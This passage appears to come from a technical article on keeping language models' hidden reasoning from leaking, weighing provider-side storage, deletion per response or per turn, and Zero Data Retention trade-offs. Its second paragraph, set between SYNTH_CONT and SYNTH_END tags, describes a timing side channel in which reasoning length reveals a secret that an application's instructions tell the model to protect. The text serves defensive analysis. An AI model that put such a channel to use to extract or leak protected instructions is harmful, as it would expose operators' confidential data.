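Storing the reasoning at the provider keeps it out of public logs, and Panfilov and colleagues consider this a robust defence. But the provider must then keep a copy, which customers with Zero Data Retention want to avoid. Deleting the reasoning after every response leaves nothing to steal, but an agent would lose its reasoning at each tool call. As a compromise, the provider could hold the reasoning until the user turn ends and then delete it. That would prevent leaks through old logs, but the model would lose its plan when the user writes again.

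Neither dropping earlier reasoning nor encrypting it better hides how long a model reasons. In his post on Cryptography Engineering, Green showed that reasoning time can reveal a secret that an application's instructions tell the model to protect. If the model reasons longer for one value of the secret than for another, a user can learn something about the secret from the response time, without receiving a sealed block.
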